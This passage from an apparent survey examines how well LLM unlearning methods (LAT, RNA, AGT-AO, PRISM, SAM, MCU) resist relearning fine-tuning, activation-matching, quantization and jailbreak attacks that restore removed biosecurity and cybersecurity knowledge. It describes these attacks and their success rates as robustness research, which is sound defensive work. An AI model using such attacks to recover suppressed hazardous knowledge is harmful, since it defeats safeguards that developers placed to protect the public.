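Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add a search for the worst activation change to existing unlearning methods. For each batch of forget text, the algorithm first finds

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(h+\delta)\mid D_f\big)$$

L is again the prediction loss, so $\hat\delta$ is the change of length at most ε that makes the forgotten text most predictable. The search takes several gradient steps and shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it grows longer. Training then minimizes

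$$\ell_f(h+\hat\delta\mid D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(h\mid D_r)$$

where a low forget loss $\ell_f$ means more forgetting. The structure is that of forget-side SAM, with a search over activations in place of a single step in the weights. Earlier versions of latent adversarial training looked for any change that made the model worse at its task. Sheshadri and colleagues aim the search at the specific knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

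Across their experiments, which also cover jailbreaks and backdoors, they usually perturbed four layers spread evenly through the model. When they combined the method with RMU, they got the best results by perturbing the activations immediately before the layer RMU targets, and they didn't perturb retain text.

They tested it on Zephyr-7B with RMU and with a form of gradient ascent (GA). For the relearning attack, they took just two forget examples, trained on them for 20 steps, and kept the highest accuracy from three checkpoints. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without latent adversarial training (LAT) and 59.9% with it. But the underlying scores suggest that much of this difference comes from how far the models had forgotten before the attack:

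| Subject and method | Before attack | After attack | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, GA | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Biosecurity, GA with LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU with LAT | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

(The original model scored 62.5% on biosecurity and 43.2% on cybersecurity.)

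On cybersecurity, the attack restored 6.6 points with or without LAT. This was a smaller share of the lost accuracy with LAT because that model started further below the original. On biosecurity, the LAT model regained more points than the plain one, although the plain one had already returned to its original accuracy and had little left to regain. The LAT models still ended up less accurate on hazardous questions, as intended, but these results don't show that fine-tuning restores knowledge more slowly. Adding LAT to RMU lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions.

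LAT also helped against prompts meant to bring back the removed knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-chat and then put summaries of the novels in the prompt. The model's score for familiarity with the series was 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it, while MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%. They warn that the method is hard to tune because results depend heavily on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

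### A harmless question that contains a forgotten word

RMU trains a model to produce the same meaningless activation for every token of the virology texts used for unlearning. A name that is common in those texts, such as "SARS-CoV-2", can therefore disrupt the model's processing of a whole question that has nothing to do with virology. This could happen if someone asks which planet is the largest and "SARS-CoV-2" is one of the wrong options. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares the name to the trigger of a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain word appears.

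To measure the effect, the researchers replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". Compared with the original Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two variants, and by 43.3% for six methods based on NPO or similar losses. The worst of the six lost 58.4%. If the original accuracy was about 58%, that method scored about 24%, no better than guessing. RMU models did worse as the constant c grew, so displacing the forget text's activations further also made the forgotten words more disruptive.

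Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) changes the retain loss. For RMU, it adds noise to the original model's activations, which serve as the retain target:

$$\ell_r=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h(t)-\big(h_{ref}(t)+\delta\big)\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\nu I)$$

Here t is a token of retain text. RNA adds the noise at one layer of the frozen original model, which requires no extra gradient computation. For methods such as NPO, the noise passes through the remaining layers and alters the output probabilities that serve as the retain target. RNA recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the RMU family and 51.7% for the others, though recovery for individual methods ranged from 18.5% to 91.4%. Accuracy on WMDP and ordinary MMLU questions stayed about the same. Most changes on eight other tests were below one point, but NPO lost up to 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common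 misconceptions.

The explanation for these gains is less convincing than the measurements. If the noise enters at the layer where RMU computes its retain loss, then averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert h-h_{ref}-\delta\rVert_2^2=\lVert h-h_{ref}\rVert_2^2+d\nu$$

where d is the number of entries in the activation. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so on average the gradient is the same as without noise. Any benefit in this case must come from the randomness of individual training steps. The paper's theory doesn't address this, because it assumes from the start that the finished model's activations contain noise.

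From that assumption the researchers derive an approximate probability that the new model fully rejects the effect of a forgotten word:

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g_{per}\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, and $g_{per}$ and g are the gradients of the loss with respect to the activation, with and without the word. If the two gradients have equal length and ν = η, the probability is 0.35. Making the training noise's variance four times larger raises it to 0.42, and no amount of noise can raise it above 0.5. In the experiments, too much noise eventually lowered accuracy.

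RNA protects ordinary users who query a model through an interface. The researchers say that it doesn't erase knowledge, and its threat model excludes anyone who can fine-tune the weights.

### Forgetting the same thing in other words

Unlearning can also affect too few inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, built datasets containing similar versions of each target sample, made by slightly altering images or paraphrasing questions and answers. They then unlearned only the targets. Most methods left the influence of the similar versions in place, which also made the targets harder to forget. Language models could still answer related questions outside the training data, with relatively high ROUGE scores.

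Their remedy for language models is to add noise to the embeddings, the numerical representations of the input, during unlearning. This is meant to make the model forget a small region around each sample, which should contain some of its paraphrases. RNA instead adds noise on the retain side, to keep forgetting from spreading to harmless questions. Xu and colleagues report that adding such robustness training consistently improved the unlearning methods they tested.

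Xu and colleagues found that even a model retrained from scratch without the target sample failed their test, because it still learned from the paraphrases. Their standard therefore suits requests to remove a fact, as in the aspirin example, better than requests to delete one document.

### AGT-AO: choosing when to attack

Searching for the worst activation change early in unlearning can destabilize a model whose weights are already changing fast. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, therefore regulate when the search runs. Their method, AGT-AO, solves

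$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell_f(h_f+\delta)+\ell_r(h_r)+\lambda_{ao}R$$

where $h_f$ and $h_r$ are activations on forget and retain text, and a low $\ell_f$ means more forgetting. The perturbation applies only to forget text, at layer 10 in Llama-2-7B-chat, which gave the best results. Each entry of the activation may move by up to ε. With this model's 4,096 entries, the whole perturbation can be 64ε long, so the same ε allows a far larger change here than in the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, who limit the total length.

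Training begins with a fixed number of ordinary unlearning steps. After that, the algorithm checks the length of the unlearning loss's gradient at each step. If the length is below a threshold, the algorithm searches for the worst δ and trains the model with that δ applied. Otherwise it takes another ordinary step.

The term R penalizes conflict between the forget and retain gradients:

$$R=\left(\frac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma}\quad\text{if } g_f^\top g_r<0,\qquad\text{otherwise } 0$$

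With γ = 1, the penalty is 1 for gradients that point in opposite directions and 0.75 for gradients 120 degrees apart. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient outright, as some other methods do, lowered model utility on TOFU from 0.59 to 0.47.

On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, AGT-AO lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%, and MMLU stayed at about 58%. Latent adversarial training lowered accuracy to 26.4% but lost about two points on MMLU. On TOFU, the memorization score averages four measures of how much forgotten text remains. AGT-AO scored 0.01, while a model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.29, because some overlap with the correct answers is normal. AGT-AO therefore forgot far more than retraining would. Its forget quality, the logarithm of a p-value, was −9.43. Even if this is a natural logarithm, p is only 0.00008, so the test easily distinguishes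 the AGT-AO model from the retrained one.

The ablation suggests that the gate helps, but the settings may exaggerate its effect. Without the gate, the memorization score rose to 0.60, and without any adversarial training it rose to 0.94, slightly above the 0.91 of the model before unlearning. Removing adversarial training leaves nearly the same method as SimNPO (a simplified NPO that needs no reference model) with a retain loss, yet SimNPO scored 0.20 as a separate baseline in the same experiment. Li, Zhang and colleagues probably tuned the settings for the full method and kept them when they removed its parts.

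### Robust to activation changes, but not to weight changes

A model can be robust to large changes in its activations but not to a small change in its weights. Suppose a layer has one weight w and receives one activation h. The score for a forgotten answer is wh − 2, and the model produces the answer if the score is above zero. Both models in the table have a score of −1, so neither produces it.

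| | w | h | Activation change that reaches zero | Weight change that reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

An activation change δ shifts the score by wδ, while a weight change Δ shifts it by Δh. Latent adversarial training with ε = 1 would not detect a weakness in Model A, although a weight change of just over 0.1 brings the answer back. Training against weight changes of length 1 would not detect the weakness in Model B.

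Activation training gives some protection against changes in earlier layers, which can affect the answer only through h. If an earlier layer computes h = vx with x = 5, then fine-tuning that raises v by 0.2 raises h by 1, which the search with ε = 1 already covers. Activation training doesn't guarantee protection against changes to the weights after the perturbed layer, which an attacker can also fine-tune.

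Experiments give mixed results. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, applied RMU with and without latent adversarial training to MUSE Books, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 100 forget samples. Within 50 steps, the recitation score VerbMem rose from 0.4 to 91.9 for RMU alone and from 1.0 to 93.9 with latent adversarial training, compared with 99.7 before unlearning. After the same attack, NPO with a retain loss and no perturbations scored 3.0. The base loss therefore mattered much more here than latent adversarial training.

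Li, Zhang and colleagues found more protection in their tests on TOFU, where models unlearned with AGT-AO regained knowledge more slowly during relearning than models unlearned with RMU or latent adversarial training. The AGT-AO models were also stable when their weights were rounded to 4 bits, which is a weight perturbation. The tests didn't compare AGT-AO with forget-side SAM, so they don't show whether perturbing activations protects against weight changes as well as perturbing weights does.

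### PRISM: a probe on activations and SAM on weights

Yan and colleagues' own method, PRISM, uses both kinds of perturbation. It first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the original model's activations at one layer and predicts whether the text belongs to the forget set or is harmless. To make the probe robust, they also train it on perturbed activations,

$$z_{adv}=z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z\ell)$$

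where z is the average activation over a text's tokens, ℓ is the probe's classification loss, and ε = 0.01. The adversarial search takes place only while the probe is being trained. During unlearning, PRISM freezes the probe and trains the language model so that the probe classifies forget text as harmless. The forget loss is

$$\ell_f(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta)-\gamma\log p(\text{harmless}\mid z_\theta)$$

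and a low value means more forgetting. PRISM applies SAM to this combined loss, then removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. The probe reads layer 32 for MUSE Books, 24 for MUSE News and 28 for WMDP. SAM adds about 35% to the time per step, and the probe adds about 5%.

On MUSE Books, PRISM kept more retain knowledge than forget-side SAM (49.6 vs. 32.8), and neither model could recite the novels or answer questions about them. After 100 relearning steps, the PRISM model recited less of the novels than SAM+NPO (VerbMem 6.8 vs. 15.6), but it had regained about as much factual knowledge of them (33.0, vs. 35.4 for SAM+NPO and 34.1 for NPO).

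Removing parts of PRISM shows what each kind of perturbation contributed after 100 relearning steps on MUSE Books:

| Version | Recitation (VerbMem) | Facts (KnowMem) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| Without the probe | 11.1 | 41.0 |
| Without SAM | 16.7 | 32.3 |

SAM had the larger effect on recitation, while the probe had the larger effect on facts. These are single scores without error estimates, but they suggest the two techniques don't simply duplicate each other.

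PRISM also resisted most jailbreak prompts slightly better than SAM+NPO. For instance, multi-turn attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 19.6% of the time with PRISM and 24.1% with SAM+NPO. Both models refused every prompt in a test for needless refusals, while the original model refused 87.8%.

PRISM's results on the other benchmarks are less favorable. On MUSE News, its VerbMem score rose back to 56.0 after 100 relearning steps, almost the original 58.3 and slightly worse than the 53.3 for SAM+NPO. On WMDP, PRISM lowered Llama-2-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 48.9% to 25.1%, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, which is close to guessing.

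Yan and colleagues' overall score hides some of this. It rescales each measure between the worst and best of the compared methods and combines the results with a geometric mean, so a method that is worst on any one measure scores zero overall. On MUSE News, SAM+NPO scored 0 because its PrivLeak of 109.56 was the worst, while NPO with a retain loss scored 0.076 with a PrivLeak of 109.49.

### Does SAM+NPO collapse?

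Yan and colleagues report two kinds of collapse for SAM+NPO on MUSE Books. If unlearning continues long enough, retain knowledge falls to nearly zero, as it does with gradient ascent. They avoid this in their main comparison by using a checkpoint from the first epoch. The other collapse happens during relearning. Retain knowledge fell from 32.8 to 8.7 after 50 steps of further training on the novels, although this training might be expected to restore abilities.

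| Retain knowledge | After unlearning | 50 relearning steps | 75 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 31.3 | 32.6 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 30.3 | 25.0 | 49.3 | 57.4 |
| SAM+NPO | 32.8 | 8.7 | 29 | 60.7 |
| PRISM | 49.6 | 46.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that SAM+NPO leaves the model at an unstable point, where small updates can badly damage its general abilities. But the damage was temporary, and other methods showed it too. In an attack with only 100 samples, the general-ability score fell to 6.0 after 50 steps for NPO with a retain loss, and only to 18.4 for SAM+NPO. In the main attack, removing SAM from PRISM lowered its score from 45.6 to 13.5, so SAM can't be the only cause of the damage.

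The settings also differed. One coefficient was 1.0 for SAM+NPO on Books but 2.5 for NPO and PRISM. It appears to be the weight on the retain loss, since a separate coefficient controls the NPO term. Removing both the probe and the gradient correction from PRISM essentially leaves SAM+NPO with PRISM's settings. When Yan and colleagues did this, retain knowledge fell from 30.5 to 21.5 after 50 steps, a much smaller drop than from 32.8 to 8.7.

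The retain questions for MUSE Books are about the same fictional world as the forgotten novels, so fine-tuning on the novels could have retaught the model some of the answers. The recovery by step 100 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's general abilities returned.

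## Does a flat forget loss prevent relearning?

Fan and colleagues found that forget-side SAM weakens brief relearning attacks, and they explain the effect by flatness. If all the weights near the unlearned model have also forgotten, an attacker who moves the weights a short way gains little. The explanation needs five premises:

1. Relearning is a small change to the weights.
2. The attacker wants the reverse of what the forget loss rewards.
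3. One gradient step finds roughly the worst small change.
4. Flatness within the radius ρ still helps at the distance that fine-tuning travels.
5. What holds for the samples used in training also holds for related facts.

### The attacker's distance, aim and direction

The original model has all the knowledge, so an attacker never has to move the weights further than the distance back to that model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports this distance on TOFU for a Llama model with about 1.2 billion weights. It was 0.57 for GradDiff, 0.75 for NPO, 0.77 for RMU and 0.88 for gradient ascent. At a distance of 0.75, a typical weight has moved by about 0.00002. Relearning can therefore require a very small change compared with the size of the weights, though the change may still be large compared with ρ.

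The premise about the attacker's aim holds exactly for gradient ascent and GradDiff, because reversing their forget loss gives ordinary training on the forget text. It holds nearly exactly for NPO, whose gradient has the same direction for a single example. It fails for RMU, whose forget loss grows with an activation's distance from a target. Suppose an activation was 1 before unlearning and the target is 10. The original value is 9 away from the target, but a value of 25 is 15 away. SAM's worst-case search would therefore treat 25 as a greater reversal of forgetting than 1, although no knowledge has returned. This may be one reason, besides the frozen layers, why SAM raised RMU's effectiveness after 20 relearning samples only from 0.39 to 0.42.

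Some attackers also have a different aim. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RMU models on retain text alone and measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a forgotten answer from only its first few words. Extraction strength rose from 0.105 to 0.412. Xiao and colleagues gave an attacker a copy of the original model and trained the unlearned model to reproduce its activations on some of the forgotten facts. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, this raised accuracy on other cybersecurity questions from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original model's 57.6%. A flat forget loss can still help against such attacks if they move the weights in similar directions. SAM did help when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated text.

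Over a short enough distance, the gradient gives the worst direction. SAM recomputes it at every training step, which protects the model against more than one direction. But an attack takes many steps and can change direction along the way. Suppose the forget loss has a slope of 1 along weight x and 0 along weight y, but the slope along y becomes 100 once x has moved by 0.05. SAM with ρ = 0.01 encounters only the slope of 1, while fine-tuning can reach the steep part. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to simulate whole attacks for this reason.

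### How far flatness reaches

The distances Chen and colleagues measured are 57 to 88 times the usual radius of 0.01. Their model was smaller than the 7-billion-weight model on which the radius was tuned, so the comparison is only rough. Fan and colleagues also didn't base the radius on how far an attack moves the weights.

A single fine-tuning step can be longer than the radius. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) attack an 8-billion-weight Llama model using Lion, an optimizer that moves nearly every weight by the learning rate at each step. One step is about 0.009 long at their lowest learning rate, 0.0000001, and about 0.29 long at their highest.

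The forget loss, where lower means more forgetting, is high at the original model, so no method can make it flat all the way back to that model. With β = 0.1, NPO's loss is 13.9 at the original weights. If it falls almost to zero along a straight line of length 0.75 to the final weights, its average slope is about 18.5, or 0.19 for every 0.01 travelled. SAM can move the steep part further from the final weights but can't remove it.

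Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, tested models along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. Models along much of the line behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only after a threshold. An attacker moving back along this line would therefore regain the knowledge before reaching the original weights.

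Still, SAM's benefit extends beyond one small step. After three passes over 20 forget texts, NPO+SAM had an unlearning effectiveness of 0.59, while NPO had fallen to 0.37, the original model's level. Cheng and Amiri tested a different kind of smoothing. They connected two NPO models by a curved path along which forgetting stayed stable, then averaged the weights of the two models and three points between them. The averaged model resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than ordinary NPO did. They credit a smoother loss, but the averaged model also had slightly lower accuracy on hazardous questions before fine-tuning (21.5% vs. 24.1%).

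### A flat loss or deeper forgetting?

NPO's formula suggests another explanation for SAM's benefit. NPO multiplies the gradient of each text's log-probability by a weight w, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the text becomes less likely. A short move of length ρ therefore raises the NPO loss by at most about

$$\rho\,w\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta\rVert$$

As w approaches zero, the NPO loss becomes flat even if the log-probability stays as sensitive to the model's weights as before. The table compares two hypothetical models with β = 0.1.

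| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How much less likely unlearning made the text | 10¹⁰ times | 10²⁰ times |
| Weight w | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Slope of the log-probability | 100 | 100 |
| Rise in NPO loss over a distance of 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| How much more likely the same move makes the text | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |

Model B's NPO loss is nine times flatter than Model A's, but the same change to the weights restores as much log-probability in both. B resists relearning longer only because it has forgotten more. If the slope of the log-probability stayed at 100, the attacker would have to move the weights by 0.23 to undo the forgetting in A and by 0.46 in B. SAM could turn A into B just by making the model forget more.

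Fan and colleagues train on the NPO loss, but for the forget text they plot the ordinary prediction loss, which lacks NPO's vanishing weight. This loss changes sharply around the NPO model and much less around the models trained with SAM or another smoothing technique. This is evidence that the flatness isn't just a product of NPO's formula. However, the plots follow two random directions, not the gradient that an attacker would follow. They also don't compare models that have forgotten to the same degree.

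The GradDiff results are a better check because GradDiff's forget loss has no such weight, so its gradient doesn't vanish in this way. Adding SAM to GradDiff raised effectiveness after 20 relearning samples from 0.45 to 0.65, although the scores before the attack were almost equal (0.73 and 0.72). Vanishing NPO gradients can't explain that gain, but deeper forgetting that the multiple-choice scores don't show still could. To separate the effect of flatness from that of deeper forgetting, researchers could train the method without SAM for longer, until its prediction loss on the forget text matches the SAM version's, and then attack both.

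### Retraining on some facts and testing others

An attacker who already has 20 virology texts wants to recover knowledge that isn't in them. Fan and colleagues make a model unlearn research papers and test it with multiple-choice questions, so their results extend beyond the wording used in training. But the relearning texts may contain some of the answers, so a rise in accuracy could come from knowledge that remained in the model or from the attack teaching it again.

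Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell these apart. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They make a model unlearn all of them, retrain it on a random four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining facts don't contain the answers to the test questions, so if the model now answers them correctly, the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

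They applied GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, but didn't test SAM. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The attacker trained on 628 questions for up to six passes, tried six learning rates, and kept the best result. They define

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

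with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. Retraining the original model as well corrects for any improvement that comes from practising the question format.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that lowered general accuracy by no more than 5%. The rate counts correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. For example, if accuracy was 60% originally and 53% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but with chance at 25%, only about 79% of the knowledge would have returned. Retraining still restored much of the accuracy on forgotten dates when Deeb and Roger made unlearning stronger, letting RMU reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

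Facts learned through fine-tuning gave a different result. The researchers taught the model random birthdays and then unlearned them. After retraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% is little evidence that knowledge remained. TOFU and MUSE also use facts added by fine-tuning, so tests on them may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. This evidence comes from only one fine-tuning dataset.

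To check that retraining can reveal hidden facts, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. They also attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. With a wider search over learning rates and numbers of passes, they matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model could still contain each fact in a different place, so that retraining on some facts would not reveal the others.

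### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues use the same split to test SAM, and suggest why relearning some facts brings back others. They record a model's activations on the forget text and rank directions, called components, by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and carry features that many texts share, such as their topic. The activations vary little along the many minor components, which carry details of individual texts.

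When the researchers unlearned with gradient ascent, most of the change occurred in the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%. Their simplified theory predicts that, after T attack steps, the share recovered in component k is

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σₖ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. If an attack recovers 95% of the change in one component, it recovers only about 3% in another with a hundredth of the variance. The attacker would need 100 times as many steps to recover 95% there too. The theory assumes that activations respond linearly to weight changes, so it is most reliable for short runs.

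Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), their method, removes the average activation and the dominant components before computing the forget loss:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k$$

Here v₀ is the direction of the average activation, the other vₖ are the dominant components, and K is between 8 and 32 in the main results. The researchers apply this to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a forget loss that makes the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers perpendicular to their original values. In both cases, a lower forget loss means more forgetting.

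They also combine MCU, which changes the loss, with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that changes the weight update. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. CIR removes the dominant components from both vectors and builds the update from what remains.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that CIR works because it moves the weights in directions where the attacker's loss has low curvature. If this loss is quadratic with curvature λ, the share of an unlearning change that survives T steps at learning rate η is

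$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T$$

After 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, 4% of the change remains if the curvature is 100, and 97% remains if it is 1. This argument also relies on flatness, but in the attacker's loss along the directions in which unlearning moved the weights. Forget-side SAM doesn't select those directions.

The table shows accuracy on held-out questions after the attack, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result for the unlearning method alone, with SAM, and with MCU.

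| Base method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biosecurity | Years of historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 / 57.7 / – | 66.7 / 61.9 / – | 63.4 / 62.9 / – |
| RMU | 54.6 / 53.5 / 53.9 | 49.8 / 49.0 / 48.7 | 64.3 / 65.6 / 54.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 / 49.2 / 43.3 | 47.6 / 33.0 / 39.5 | 37.4 / 36.6 / 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 / 47.4 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 48.5 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 47.4 / 49.5 |
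| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 / 28.5 / 31.6 | 29.7 / 31.4 / 26.4 | 39.4 / 36.9 / 30.9 |

SAM gave almost no protection when combined with NPO, the base loss in most of Fan and colleagues' experiments. On cybersecurity, the attack raised the NPO+SAM model's accuracy from 27.7% back to the original level of 57.7%. This attack was far longer than the one Fan and colleagues used, with 100 passes over the retraining facts for WMDP and 30 for the historical events.

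Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM's gains are limited and inconsistent, and that MCU's are larger and more reliable. Their table supports only part of this. Accuracy after the attack was lower with SAM than with MCU in six of the 12 cases where each was added to the same base method. On average, SAM lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and MCU by 4.6. MCU was more consistent: it improved the result in all 12 cases, compared with 10 for SAM. CIR had a much larger effect than either, lowering accuracy by an average of 15.5 points when added to RMU or MLP Breaking alone.

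Several details make the comparison of SAM and MCU uncertain. The entries for MLP Breaking with SAM are identical for cybersecurity and historical events on every measure, probably because of a copying error. Without the historical events entry, SAM does better in five of the 11 remaining cases. The held-out fifth contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biosecurity questions, so differences of a few points may depend on which questions were chosen. The paper explains how the researchers tuned K but not how they tuned SAM's radius. They also stopped methods after different amounts of damage to performance on general text. On the cybersecurity task, NPO's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 58% and NPO+SAM's by only 10%, so SAM might have protected NPO better with a longer run. In other cases SAM did reduce utility. On biosecurity, RMU with CIR scored 57.2% on MMLU with SAM and 63.5% with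 MCU.

The evidence for the explanation itself is stronger. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after the cybersecurity attack was 37.6%, compared with 31.6% for MCU, even though the random version was less accurate before the attack.

### Which weights move

If unlearning lasts longer when the weights move in certain directions, how far they move should be a poor guide to robustness. Chen and colleagues tested this because earlier work had proposed distance as a predictor of robustness. The table gives their averages for the small Llama model on TOFU under attacks with retain text, forget text and both. Lower extraction strength means more forgetting. Selective pruning is an earlier method that sets groups of weights to zero, and Forget-Retain Pruning is Chen and colleagues' own method.

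| Method | Distance moved | Extraction strength before attack | After attack | Utility before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.126 | 0.248 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.486 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 81.4 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.494 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but attacks restored more than three times as much unlearned knowledge after RMU as after NPO. Selective pruning moved the weights furthest but was still easier to reverse than Forget-Retain Pruning.

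Chen and colleagues propose a different predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap. It uses the activation of each weight's input, which is $x_j^f$ on forget text and $x_j^r$ on retain text. From these they calculate how important the weight $W_{ij}$ is to each kind of text:

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

(A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) If D contains the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the score is

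$$\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

The score is high when unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forget text but not those that matter for the retain text. This should predict robustness because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If an input is active on virology text and inactive on Wikipedia, fine-tuning on Wikipedia can't change the weights attached to it, so unlearning's changes to those weights remain. The argument is weaker if the attacker has virology text, which activates the input again.

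Across 30 unlearned models attacked with both kinds of text, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge restored, compared with −0.36 for distance. A more negative value means a better predictor. Excluding the models made by Forget-Retain Pruning, a method the researchers built on the same idea, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance.

The score can't be used to determine whether SAM improves NPO, because the main comparison didn't include SAM and the score mainly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change all of them a little. On the small Llama model, selective pruning scored about 100 times as high as any of the four methods that change all weights, and differences among those four were tiny. Changing selected weights can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, Forget-Retain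 Pruning lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and it stayed low after fine-tuning on retain text, but MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### Rounding the weights

Weights can also change when nobody is attacking the model. Developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a few levels to save memory. With 4 bits, the step between levels is the largest weight in a block divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.07, the step is 0.01 and rounding moves each weight by up to 0.005. For a model with 7 billion such weights, the total change has a length of about 240, or 24,000 times SAM's usual radius.

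Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of MUSE News at full precision but 54% after 4-bit quantization. They attribute this difference to a sharp forget loss. (In their discussion, a low forget loss means more forgetting, although their training objective uses the opposite sign.) To reduce it, they find weights where the forget loss is steep compared with the retain loss, and round the rows containing those weights while training on the forget loss.

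| MUSE News | Recitation of forget text | Knowledge of forget text | Knowledge of retain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| NPO with retain term, full precision | 16.6 | 36.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO with retain term, 4-bit | 34.1 | 53.7 | 48.8 |
| The same with noise on sensitive weights, 4-bit | 23.6 | 35.1 | 36.3 |

A simpler explanation is that quantization may largely restore the original model, whatever the shape of the forget loss. After rounding, the NPO model scores almost the same as the rounded original on all three measures, and it even regains knowledge of the retain text. If unlearning changes a typical weight by 0.00002 and the rounding step is 0.01, the rounded value changes for only about one weight in 500.

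The remedy's success fits both explanations, because training with rounded weights may flatten the loss but also favors changes large enough to survive rounding. Wang and colleagues compared their full method with SURE, an earlier method for the same problem, but not with SAM. Resistance to quantization is therefore weak evidence that a flat forget loss would resist an attacker.

### Which premises survive

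The assumption that relearning is a small change holds, because common unlearning methods keep the weights very close to their original values. The assumption about the attacker's aim holds for GradDiff and approximately for NPO, but not for RMU or for attackers who use other objectives. A single gradient step approximates the start of an attack fairly well, but not the rest of it.

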